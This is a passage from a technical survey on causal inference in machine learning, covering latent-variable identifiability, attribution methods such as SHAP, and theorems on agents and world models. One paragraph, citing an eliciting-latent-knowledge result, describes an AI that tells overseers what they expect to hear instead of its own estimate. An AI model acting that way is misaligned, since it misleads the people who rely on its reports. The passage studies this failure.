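The main objection to this line of work is that its assumptions are hard to check on real data. Latent variables are unmeasured, so an analyst can't directly observe how many there are or whether an intervention affected only one of them. In the example with the halved coefficient, a soft intervention on b looked exactly like a perfect intervention on b − a, so an analyst who assumed perfect interventions would recover the wrong variable and see no sign of a problem.

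Assumptions about paired data may also fail in practice. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark of images taken before and after an action, notes that earlier work often assumes the same noise in both images. Brehmer and colleagues think real sequences are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, and call their own setting "far from practical".

Some of the assumptions have testable consequences. In the linear model, an intervention on a single latent variable changes the inverse covariance matrix of the data by a matrix of rank one or two, so a higher rank would show that the intervention changed several variables. Squires and colleagues developed a statistical test for consequences of the single-target assumption, and it worked well in their experiments. More interventions can also help. If a second soft intervention on b reduced the coefficient to 0.5 instead of 1, no single choice of latent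 variable would make both look like perfect interventions.

Analysts can also check a candidate graph by testing how well a model based on it fits new data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated 50 systems with two latent variables and fitted some models with the right graph and intervention targets and others with the wrong ones. In most cases the right model fitted held-out data best, and only the right model reliably recovered the latent variables. All the models correctly assumed two latent variables and perfect interventions. The experiment shows that analysts can use fit to select the right graph when those assumptions hold, but with real data they would have to justify the assumptions separately.

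## How a trained model's mechanism differs from the process that generated its data

The methods described so far try to recover a data-generating graph, but engineers usually train a neural network to predict one variable from others. A network can do this as well as the data allow even if its mechanism computes a cause from its effects, which reverses the direction of causation in the world.

### One classifier, two possible worlds

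Suppose that 10% of a population has a disease. The disease causes a symptom in 80% of the people who have it, and 10% of healthy people have the same symptom for unrelated reasons. Then 17% of the population has the symptom, including 8% who also have the disease. A classifier that learns to predict the disease from the symptom will therefore output 0.08/0.17 = 0.47 for people with the symptom and 0.02/0.83 = 0.024 for everyone else.

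Suppose everyone takes a drug that suppresses the symptom and has no other effect. The output drops to 0.024 for every patient, while 10% of them still have the disease. The symptom causes the model's output but not the disease. The classifier's probabilities were exactly right for the original population, so more training on the same kind of records would not have helped.

Looking inside the network would not help either. In a hypothetical second world where the symptom comes first, 17% of people develop it. The symptom leads to the disease in 47% of them, and 2.4% of the others get the disease anyway.

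| | Disease causes symptom | Symptom causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the symptom | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Output without the symptom | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Output if everyone takes the drug | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Share with the disease if everyone takes the drug | 10% | 2.4% |

Both worlds produce the same distribution of records. Training on the same records with the same random seed gives a network with identical weights, so no one can tell from the network which world the records came from. This argument assumes that the training data are purely observational. If training also rewards a network for performing well under interventions, the network may have to track the world's graph.

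### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that the same problem arises for nearly every system. Pearl's hierarchy has three levels of questions: association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a given structural causal model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that agrees with the given model on all the lower-level questions also agrees with it on all the higher-level ones. If interventions collapsed to associations, for example, enough observational data would answer every question about interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem is that the set of models in which any level collapses has measure zero.

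In informal statements of the theorem, "almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of having a level that collapses to the one below it. The word "almost" is needed only because the counterfactual level can collapse to the intervention level. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y always copies X, experiments settle every counterfactual question. The intervention level never collapses to the association level.

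The proof of this last claim has two cases. In the first, the variables depend on one another, and an alternative model can use a single hidden noise term to determine all of them directly. In the disease example, a hidden factor would assign each person to one of four groups (with or without the disease, with or without the symptom) in the right proportions. The records would look the same, but neither the disease nor the symptom would affect the other.

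If no variable depends on any other, the rival model needs an effect that never shows up in the records. Let U₁ and U₂ be fair coin tosses. In the true model, U₁ decides whether a patient gets a treatment and U₂ decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the rival model:

- The patient gets the treatment if the two coins match.
- The patient recovers if U₁ = 1, or if U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1 and the patient gets the treatment.

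The second route to recovery never occurs naturally, because the coins don't match in those cases, so the patient goes untreated. Treatment and recovery are therefore independent in both models' records, and half the patients recover. But if everyone got the treatment, the recovery rate would stay at 50% in the true model and rise to 75% in the rival. Faithfulness would rule out the rival, but the analyst has to assume it.

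The theorem covers acyclic models whose variables take finitely many values, and it allows hidden common causes. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a parallel result that defines negligible sets topologically rather than probabilistically. Neither result rules out causal inference. The theorem guarantees only that some questions stay open without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that an analyst can often answer particular questions by combining the data with assumptions, such as a known graph.

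A model's output can be misleading even about a variable that is a cause. In the clinic described earlier, a network trained on the recorded treatments and recoveries would favour treatment 1, although treatment 0 would cure more people if everyone received it.

### Networks that fit the data and disagree about interventions

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, study neural networks designed to answer questions about interventions, which ordinary classifiers are not. A neural causal model is a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks and whose noise terms are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The paper proves that for any structural causal model with finitely many values per variable, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. But many other neural causal models fit the same observational data, and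 the causal hierarchy theorem applies to these models too.

Xia and colleagues use a study of diet and blood pressure as their example. In the records, 37.5% of people who eat many vegetables have high blood pressure, compared with 70% of people who don't. The researchers construct four neural causal models that reproduce the joint distribution exactly. The table gives the share of people who would have high blood pressure under two interventions.

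| Model | Everyone eats many vegetables | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| True process | 47% | 66% |
| Diet affects blood pressure, no hidden cause | 37.5% | 70% |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 52% | 52% |
| Hidden cause, first column as high as possible | 65% | 30% |
| Hidden cause, first column as low as possible | 21% | 30% |

An analyst who trained the second or the last of these networks would conclude that vegetables lower blood pressure. From the other two, the analyst would infer no effect or a harmful one. All four fit the data perfectly, so neither a larger network nor more records would help to choose between them.

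Building assumptions about the graph into the network does help. These assumptions specify which variables each function may use and which variables may share a hidden cause. Xia and colleagues test whether an effect is identifiable by training two such networks to fit the data, one making the effect as large as possible and the other making it as small as possible. If the two networks agree on the effect, the data and the graph together determine it. In the diet example, if the graph allows a hidden cause, the networks would end up at 65% and 21%. In simulations on small graphs, the gap between the two networks was mostly below 0.03 when the effect was identifiable and mostly above it otherwise.

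### Shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that correlates with the outcome in the training data but does not cause it. Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a certain scan for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. A classifier whose only input is whether a doctor ordered the scan will output 0.67 for patients with an order and 0.012 for patients without one. These predictions are sharper than those based on the symptom. But at a hospital that scans everyone, the classifier would output 0.67 for every patient, even though only 10% have the disease.

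The symptom doesn't cause the disease either, but a classifier that used it would still work at the second hospital, as long as the disease produces the symptom in the same way there. So a feature can be a reliable predictor without being a cause. The scan order is a poor predictor because its link to the disease depends on local policy. Changing either feature would not prevent the disease.

*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a shortcut. It uses data from a marketing experiment in which a company e-mailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who then visited its website. To the customers' details it adds a "leak", a column equal to the outcome plus some noise. A classifier trained on this table reached an AUC of 0.998, where 1 means that it ranks every visitor above every non-visitor and 0.5 is chance. The score was due entirely to the leak, which could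 not have caused anyone to visit.

Shortcuts also complicate some counterfactual questions about the model itself. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, consider networks that rate the attractiveness of faces in photographs. One network responds to the person's smile, and another to a different factor that, in the data, is present exactly when the person smiles. For any photograph in the data, the two networks give the same rating. But if a smiling person had not smiled and the other factor had stayed as it was, only the first network's rating would have changed.

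Hwang and colleagues prove that, for networks that work directly from pixels, observational data never determine how the output would have changed if something in the photographed scene, such as a person's smile, had been different. The answer depends on how the photograph would have changed, which is a fact about the world. Predicting from labelled concepts instead of pixels doesn't always solve this. Smiling affects whether a person's cheekbones look high, so the answer for a model that uses both concepts depends on that effect too. One remedy is to restrict the features a model may use, which makes it somewhat less accurate. To choose the features, an analyst needs to know only which ones are downstream of the smile, not the whole causal graph.

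### Two ways to divide the credit

Feature attribution methods divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Many of them use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The method reveals the features of a case one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. It then averages these credits over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

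Here S is the set of features revealed before feature i, and the value function v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. There are two main ways to define it for a model f:

- Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The unknown features vary as they do among cases that share the known values.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The known features are set by hand, and the unknown ones vary as they do in the whole population.

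The two agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out. To see how they can differ, suppose that an insurer's model computes a risk score equal to 10 times a customer's weight. The model also receives the number of hours the customer spends sitting, but ignores it. Both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a customer with a value of 1 on both, the score is 10, and the credits are:

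| Value function and order | Credit to weight | Credit to sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Observational, weight first | 10 | 0 |
| Observational, sitting first | 2 | 8 |
| Observational, average | 6 | 4 |
| Interventional, either order | 10 | 0 |

When the hours of sitting come first, the customer's expected weight rises from 0 to 0.8, so the expected score rises to 8. Sitting therefore gets credit although the model never uses it. A customer of average weight (0) who sits a lot (1) has a score of 0, the same as the average score. The observational method still credits sitting with +4 and weight with −4, while the interventional method gives both zero.

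The disease classifier has only one feature, so both methods give the same answer. When a patient has the symptom, they attribute 0.47 − 0.10 = 0.37 of the output to it. This correctly describes the classifier's output, but the symptom has no effect on the disease.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the interventional value function is the right one and that earlier work had confused observing a feature with setting it. The theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, uses the observational version, but parts of the package used the interventional version as an approximation. They argued that this approximation was the correct method and that attempts to "improve" it were a mistake.

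The case for their view is that a model's inputs are separate, so changing the number entered for hours of sitting does not change the number entered for weight. Flaxman and colleagues explain that the interventional method in effect assumes a flat graph, with no arrows between features. This assumption is correct for a network's inputs but usually wrong for the things in the world that the inputs measure. "Interventional" therefore refers to setting the model's inputs, and does not mean that the credits assigned to features are effects on the real outcome.

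Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, responded that neither method is right in general. Critics of the observational method usually object that it gives credit to features the model doesn't use. In one of the paper's tests, a linear model predicted five-year mortality without using BMI, but the observational method still gave BMI credit because BMI was correlated with features the model did use. Critics of the interventional method usually object that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as a newborn's age combined with an adult's height. Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional method for understanding a particular model and the observational method for learning about the process behind the data, and they support this advice with two experiments.

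The first experiment used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked the features for each applicant by Shapley value, and then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The design nearly guarantees this, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its difference from the average, which is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average. The experiment also shows only how applicants could change the model's prediction, not that the same changes would make them more likely to repay.

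The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the interventional one did, because it also assigned importance to causal genes that the Lasso had left out in favour of correlated ones. Switching to an Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated features, improved the interventional ranking in much the same way. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

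The gene experiment is weaker evidence about causes than it may appear. In the simulation, the drug response affects no gene and shares no hidden cause with any of them, so every gene that predicts the response is either a cause or correlated with one. If the drug response had affected some genes, the observational method would have credited those genes too. "True to the data" here means true to the correlations in the data, which several causal graphs may explain.

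*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third approach, which uses the world's causal graph. It sets a feature in the world, lets the change spread to other features along the arrows, and then computes the model's output. In the insurance example, if sitting causes weight gain, weight gets 6 and sitting gets 4. If being heavier causes people to sit more, weight gets 10 and sitting gets 0. The two features have the same joint distribution as the Gaussian pair in the earlier example, so observational data alone cannot determine which answer is right.

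Access to the model also matters. If weight and sitting always took the same value, a model that used only weight and a model that used only sitting would make identical predictions, but their interventional credits would be reversed. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) therefore argue in *ExplainerPFN* that someone who has only a model's predictions and cannot query it on new inputs can sensibly aim only for attributions that are true to the data.

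### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes when one feature takes a given value x for everyone and the other features, X_C, stay as recorded:

PD(x) = E[f(x, X_C)]

Zhao and Hastie showed when such a plot also describes the world. As *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) summarises their result, the plot estimates the feature's causal effect on the outcome if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. This means that they block every path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the feature, and that none of them is downstream of it. In that case the effect of an intervention is

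P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

where the sum runs over the values c of the other features. If the model has learned the conditional expectation of the outcome correctly, the plot performs the same averaging.

In the earlier example, where salt raises blood pressure and blood pressure strains the heart, this works for blood pressure but not for salt. An ideal model predicts strain from blood pressure and ignores salt. The plot for blood pressure has a slope of 1, which is the true effect. The plot for salt is flat, although one more unit of salt raises strain by one unit. The condition fails for salt because the other features include blood pressure, which is downstream of salt.

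The disease classifier's plot rises from 0.024 when the symptom is absent to 0.47 when it is present. The arrow from disease to symptom is itself a path into the symptom feature, and no other variable can block it. The data must also satisfy positivity, which failed in the clinic because its oldest patients never received treatment 1.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that partial dependence plots, such as the flat one for salt, display natural direct effects on the model's output, which are the effects of changing one feature while the others keep their recorded values. A "total dependence plot" lets the change spread to the other features first, and for salt it would have a slope of 1, but drawing one requires a causal model of the features. *Causality Learning* (2020) suggests that partial dependence plots can help to discover causal relationships between features, but under Zhao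 and Hastie's condition, an analyst must already know a good deal about the graph before reading a plot causally.

### Predictive and causal attribution on five small graphs

Flaxman and colleagues compared SHAP with a method that tries to estimate effects in the world directly. Their network, FADO, takes a table of observational data and estimates, for each feature, how many standard deviations the outcome would change if someone raised that feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above. They trained FADO on simulated tables from 11 families of structural causal models, where they could calculate the true effects.

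They then tested it on five small graphs with outcome Y, using 50 sets of random arrow weights for each. These are the average results:

| Graph | Feature | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| X ← Z → Y | X | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| X → M → Y | X | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| X → M → Y | M | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Y → X | X | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| X → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

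SHAP gives the same score, 0.52, to a direct cause of Y and to an effect of Y. It also gives almost no score to X in the chain X → M → Y, because X doesn't improve the prediction of Y when M is already an input. All of these scores may accurately describe the predictive model. But someone who used them to decide what to change in order to influence Y would waste effort on the effect of Y and overlook X, which is a real cause.

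FADO separates causes from non-causes in all five graphs, although it underestimates the true effects by 30% to 50%. It can't be relying on independences alone, because X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent. Flaxman and colleagues attribute its success to training data dominated by non-Gaussian-noise systems, whose arrow directions are often identifiable.

When the effects are not identifiable, FADO's estimate depends on its training. With unlimited data, an ideal version of FADO would return an average over all the causal models that fit the data, weighted by how common they were in training. For example, two Gaussian variables X and Y might have a correlation of 0.8, with an effect of X on Y of 1.6 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. If both directions were equally common in training, the average would be 0.8, which is wrong in either case.

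The simulations show the same dependence on identifiability. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects over 500 systems of each kind, with five features each:

| Method | Linear, non-Gaussian | Linear, Gaussian | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| LiNGAM | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| FADO | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The interventional version of SHAP and two others performed similarly, and all three scored a leak higher than any other added column with no causal effect. The dispute over value functions matters for describing a model, but settling it would not make SHAP a measure of causes.

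FADO did less well on real data. In the marketing experiment, it estimated an effect of 1.03 for the leak, whose true effect is zero. The leak has the same structure as the graph Y → X, which FADO had handled perfectly in simulation. It also estimated −0.01 for the e-mail, whose effect in the randomised experiment was 0.22. In a laboratory device with coloured lights and sensors, FADO gave a score of 0.92 to an infrared sensor that has no effect on the outcome, higher than it gave any of the real causes. It did better on 124 real randomised trials, where its estimates for the treatment correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects.

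FADO's error bars do not solve the problem of unidentifiable effects. Flaxman and colleagues computed 95% intervals by resampling the rows of each table. In linear systems, these intervals contained the true effect for 83% of real causes when effects were identifiable, but for only 25% when they were not. Resampling measures how much an estimate varies between samples, and this variation can be small even when graphs with very different effects fit the data equally well.

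## When training makes a model learn the world's causal structure

The disease classifier was as accurate as its records allowed, but it failed once everyone took the symptom-suppressing drug. Suppose training had also required good decisions under the drug and after many other changes to the population. A successful model would have to act differently depending on whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every change in a large family of changes, an observer can reconstruct the world's causal graph from those decisions.

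### The decision problem and the family of changes

The agent observes some of the environment's variables, or none, and makes one decision. It then receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. A policy is a rule that gives a decision for each possible observation. The environment's variables include all their common causes, and each variable takes finitely many values.

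The theorem makes two assumptions about this problem:

- The decision does not affect any variable that influences the utility. A diagnosis meets this condition because it doesn't change the disease, but a treatment does not.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment. If one were, an agent could succeed without knowing anything about its surroundings.

The changes are "local interventions", which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, f can set a variable to a constant or swap 0 and 1. The family also includes changes that hide some of the agent's inputs, and mixtures that apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told which change has occurred but can't retrain.

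For all such problems except a set of measure zero, the optimal policies under all these changes determine the causal graph and joint distribution of the variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly. In one exception, a variable affects only the spread of a second variable, while the utility depends only on the second variable's average, so changing the first variable never changes the best decision.

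### Finding an arrow from the agent's choices

The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision switches. In both of the worlds that could have produced the disease records, 10% of people have the disease. Suppose an agent guesses whether a random patient has it, without seeing the patient, and earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

If an experimenter gives everyone the symptom, 10% have the disease in the first world and 47% in the second. Both shares are below half, so the best guess is "healthy" either way, and this choice alone reveals nothing about the arrow. Now mix in a second intervention that gives everyone the disease. With probability q the experimenter sets only the symptom, and with probability 1 − q the disease. If p is the share with the disease when the experimenter sets only the symptom, the share in the mixture is qp + (1 − q). The best guess switches when this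 equals one half, which happens at

q = 1 / (2(1 − p))

An observer can find the switching point by trying many values of q, and then solve for p.

| First intervention in the mixture | Switching point if disease causes symptom | Switching point if symptom causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the symptom | 0.556 | 0.944 |
| Nobody has the symptom | 0.556 | 0.512 |

The symptom affects the disease if and only if the two switching points differ, in which case the observer can calculate how large the effect is.

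This agent's utility ignores the symptom, so its guesses can't show whether the disease affects the symptom. In Richens and Everitt's own example, the utility depends on both variables, and the same procedure measures the effect in each direction. For larger graphs, the observer starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works backwards. At each step, interventions fix the variables that are off the path, leaving only one unknown probability, which the switching point reveals. The observer must know the utility function but doesn't need to see any of the environment's variables.

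None of this conflicts with the causal hierarchy theorem, because a list of the best decisions under interventions is already information about interventions.

### Imperfect agents and what their training data must contain

Real agents are rarely optimal, and their regret is the utility they lose compared with the best policy. If an agent's regret is at most δ after every change, an observer can still reconstruct an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The model may also miss weak arrows. If δ is large enough, an observer may learn nothing from the agent's decisions, since even random guessing would meet the bound.

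Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two binary variables that the observer could not see. They recovered the causal models from the agents' policies and measured how errors in the graph and joint distribution depended on the regret bound. They also proved the converse of their theorem, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small regret.

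The theorem implies that an algorithm can turn a dataset into an agent with low regret after every change only if the dataset identifies the causal graph. This is because anyone could run the algorithm, query the agent and read off the graph. The disease records don't identify the graph, so without further assumptions, no algorithm trained on them alone can guarantee good decisions after every change. Unlabelled data from a changed population might help. If the disease becomes more common and the symptom does too, this suggests an arrow from disease to symptom.

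So the theorem is better read as a limit on how robust ordinary training can make an agent. It gives no reason to expect such training to produce a causal model.

### Agents that pursue goals

The first theorem excludes agents whose actions change the environment, such as robots. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for such agents. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see all of them, and that every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching a place and then performing an action there, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is assumed to achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

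From this agent's policy, an observer can estimate the transition probabilities, which give the chance P of moving to each state after each action. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer offers the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts, and the agent can choose between "it opens on at most k of ten attempts" and "it opens on more than k". An optimal agent picks the second goal when k is 2 and the first when k is 3, which puts the probability near 0.3. Longer sequences give finer estimates. For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error bound is 0.10 when n = 51 and 0.01 when n = 5,001. With δ = 0.5 these rise only to 0.14 and 0.014, so even the policy of an agent that often fails at long goals must closely determine the transition probabilities. Rare events are harder to estimate. For P = 0.01 and n = 51, the error bound is 0.02,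 twice the probability itself.

The result requires long goals. If an agent is optimal only for goals that succeed or fail with its next action, its policy need not constrain the transition probabilities at all.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

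But transition probabilities do not always determine the full causal graph. Suppose each day's state records whether a patient has the disease and whether they have the symptom. The transition probabilities give the joint distribution of tomorrow's disease and symptom, given today's state and the action. If no available action changes one of them separately, an arrow from tomorrow's disease to tomorrow's symptom and an arrow the other way can fit these probabilities equally well. An agent can plan perfectly with its existing actions without knowing which arrow is right. If someone introduced the symptom-suppressing drug, the agent would need to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

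### From the agent's behaviour to the network's mechanism

An agent can be robust without containing a causal graph. For example, it could consist only of a table of switching points, with the entry 0.556 for both symptom interventions in the example above. The table gives the best guess for every mixture of those interventions with the one that gives everyone the disease. An observer can calculate from the table that the symptom doesn't affect the disease, but the agent never performs that calculation, and no part of it represents the missing arrow.

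Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is compatible with this example. They also write that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of having learned a causal model. Here "understanding" has to mean that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem concerns a model encoded in the policy and does not establish that the agent uses that model for planning or anything else.

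A table covering every change in a large environment would be enormous, so a compact network that did equally well would probably have to reuse some shared causal structure. This argument about how networks compress information is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorems. Testing it requires looking inside the network.

The required changes also cover far more than ordinary training data does. They include interventions on every relevant variable, even those the agent never observes, and every mixture of these interventions. A language model's training text may describe many experiments, but nobody has shown that the text covers all these changes or that the resulting model has low regret across them.

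### Predicting an agent from one environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine what an observer who sees an agent's decisions and their results in a single training environment can infer about what the agent will do after an intervention. They assume that the agent acts as if it consulted an internal structural causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in that environment.

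In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on whether the patient's blood pressure is high. The AI has learned the exact effects of both treatments on patients like those in training. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen:

| | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
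|---|---|---|
| Training environment, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The observer can't tell from the AI's behaviour which model it has, and can infer only that, under that model, the advantage of treatment 1 is between −40 and +80 percentage points.

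Sometimes the bounds are tight enough to be useful. Suppose instead that 90% of patients in training already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and that among them treatment 1 worked for 80% and treatment 0 for 30%. Even if the other 10% respond in the way least favourable to treatment 1, it still beats treatment 0 by at least 35 percentage points, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. Watching the AI in several environments tightens the bounds further. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

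These bounds help explain the strength of the earlier theorem. Many causal models are consistent with an agent's behaviour in one environment. Richens and Everitt can narrow them to one because they assume access to the agent's behaviour in every environment.

The same gap affects attempts to train an AI to report what its model contains. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. Suppose people use readings from a weather station to judge an AI's answers about the weather, and their judgements are correct throughout training. An AI that reports its own best estimate and an AI that predicts the people's judgement will give the same answers during training, but different answers once an instrument jams and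 misleads the people.

### A transformer that learns a graph

Researchers have found a causal graph directly in the weights of some small networks. Nichani, Damian and Lee trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on synthetic sequences (*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, 2024). Each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. For instance, the second and third tokens might depend on the first, and the fourth on the second. The graph of these dependencies is the same in every sequence, but the probabilities that link parent to child differ between sequences. The last token is random, and the network has to predict what would follow it.

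A good strategy is to find earlier tokens whose parent matched the last token and see what values they took. The trained networks did this in two layers. In the first, each position with a parent attended to that parent, so the matrix of attention weights became a copy of the graph. The second layer found the positions whose parent matched the last token and averaged the tokens at those positions.

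Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this solution in a simplified two-layer transformer, provided the sequences are long enough. The first layer's gradient measures how informative each earlier token is about the current one. Along a chain A → B → C, B is more informative about C than A is, so the weight on B, the true parent, grows fastest. In experiments where tokens had two or three parents, each attention head learned a different parent, although the proof doesn't cover this case.

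This is the strongest evidence in the section that a network can represent a data-generating graph and use it. But the task makes the graph unusually easy to identify. Arrows can only run forwards in the sequence, so the order of the tokens fixes their direction. Every variable is a visible token, and there are no hidden common causes. The training signal responds to statistical dependence, which in this task is strongest between parent and child. Such a signal could not determine the direction of the arrows in the disease records.

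### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary motion can serve as a test because its mechanism is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the next position in solar systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

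The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet, to see how it would extrapolate. Its force predictions were poor. They also trained it to predict the size of the force and searched for a formula that described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The five formulas all differed, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

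The comparison may put the transformer at a disadvantage. A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does. The comparison model received the masses, while the transformer had only positions, which may not have been enough to identify the masses.

A test on the board game Othello avoids this problem, because the list of moves determines the board. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict moves, then trained them further on small datasets in which each board had a random label. A network that had learned to represent the board should give the same label to different games that reach the same position. The transformer scored 0.703 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, and an identical transformer without the Othello training scored 0.708. The other four types improved with Othello training, but all five became worse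 at distinguishing different boards. They were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. Predicting a legal next move requires only the set of legal moves, so distinguishing such boards would have helped little in training.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure on orbits to the design of the network. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours, which it did imperfectly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the training inputs so that errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They then tested how well a linear function of its activations could recover two kinds of quantity, with these R² values:

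| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

When the network saw two positions, it encoded forces, as in Newton's account, and when it saw 100, it encoded the ellipse, as in Kepler's. Both descriptions fit the orbits, and the network's design determined which one it learned. The network that saw 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have favored the one that represented the force less accurately.

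These recovery scores show that activations contain information about the force, but not that the network uses it to compute the next position. The method also requires researchers to know in advance which quantity to look for.

The orbit results are consistent with the theorems about robust agents, because the networks in these experiments never had to predict what would happen if the sun lost half its mass or something knocked a planet off course. That would require something like Newton's law, whereas Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict an undisturbed orbit.

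### Recovering variables without their arrows

Other theorems concern the variables that a network represents rather than the relations between them. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and Juhos, 2024) proves that, for data generated in a particular way, an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy recovers the latent variables behind the data up to a linear transformation. Cross-entropy is the standard loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Classifiers also recovered the variables in simulations and on a standard benchmark for disentanglement. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, linear functions of the activations could recover proxies for such variables.

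In many language models, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, if one model has a linear property of this kind, so does every other model that gives the same next-token probabilities. So the property isn't an accident of one training run. But the theorem doesn't establish which causal process in the world produced the text.

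Recovery up to a linear transformation can leave the graph completely open. In the earlier example, blood pressure equals salt intake plus independent Gaussian noise, each with variance 1. All three of these pairs are linear transformations of one another:

- Salt and pressure, which are dependent because salt raises pressure.
- Salt and (pressure − salt), which are independent because the difference is just the noise.
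- Pressure and (salt − pressure/2), which are also independent.

If any one of these pairs is a linear function of a network's activations, so are the other two. The first pair has an arrow between its variables, while the other two look like unconnected causes.

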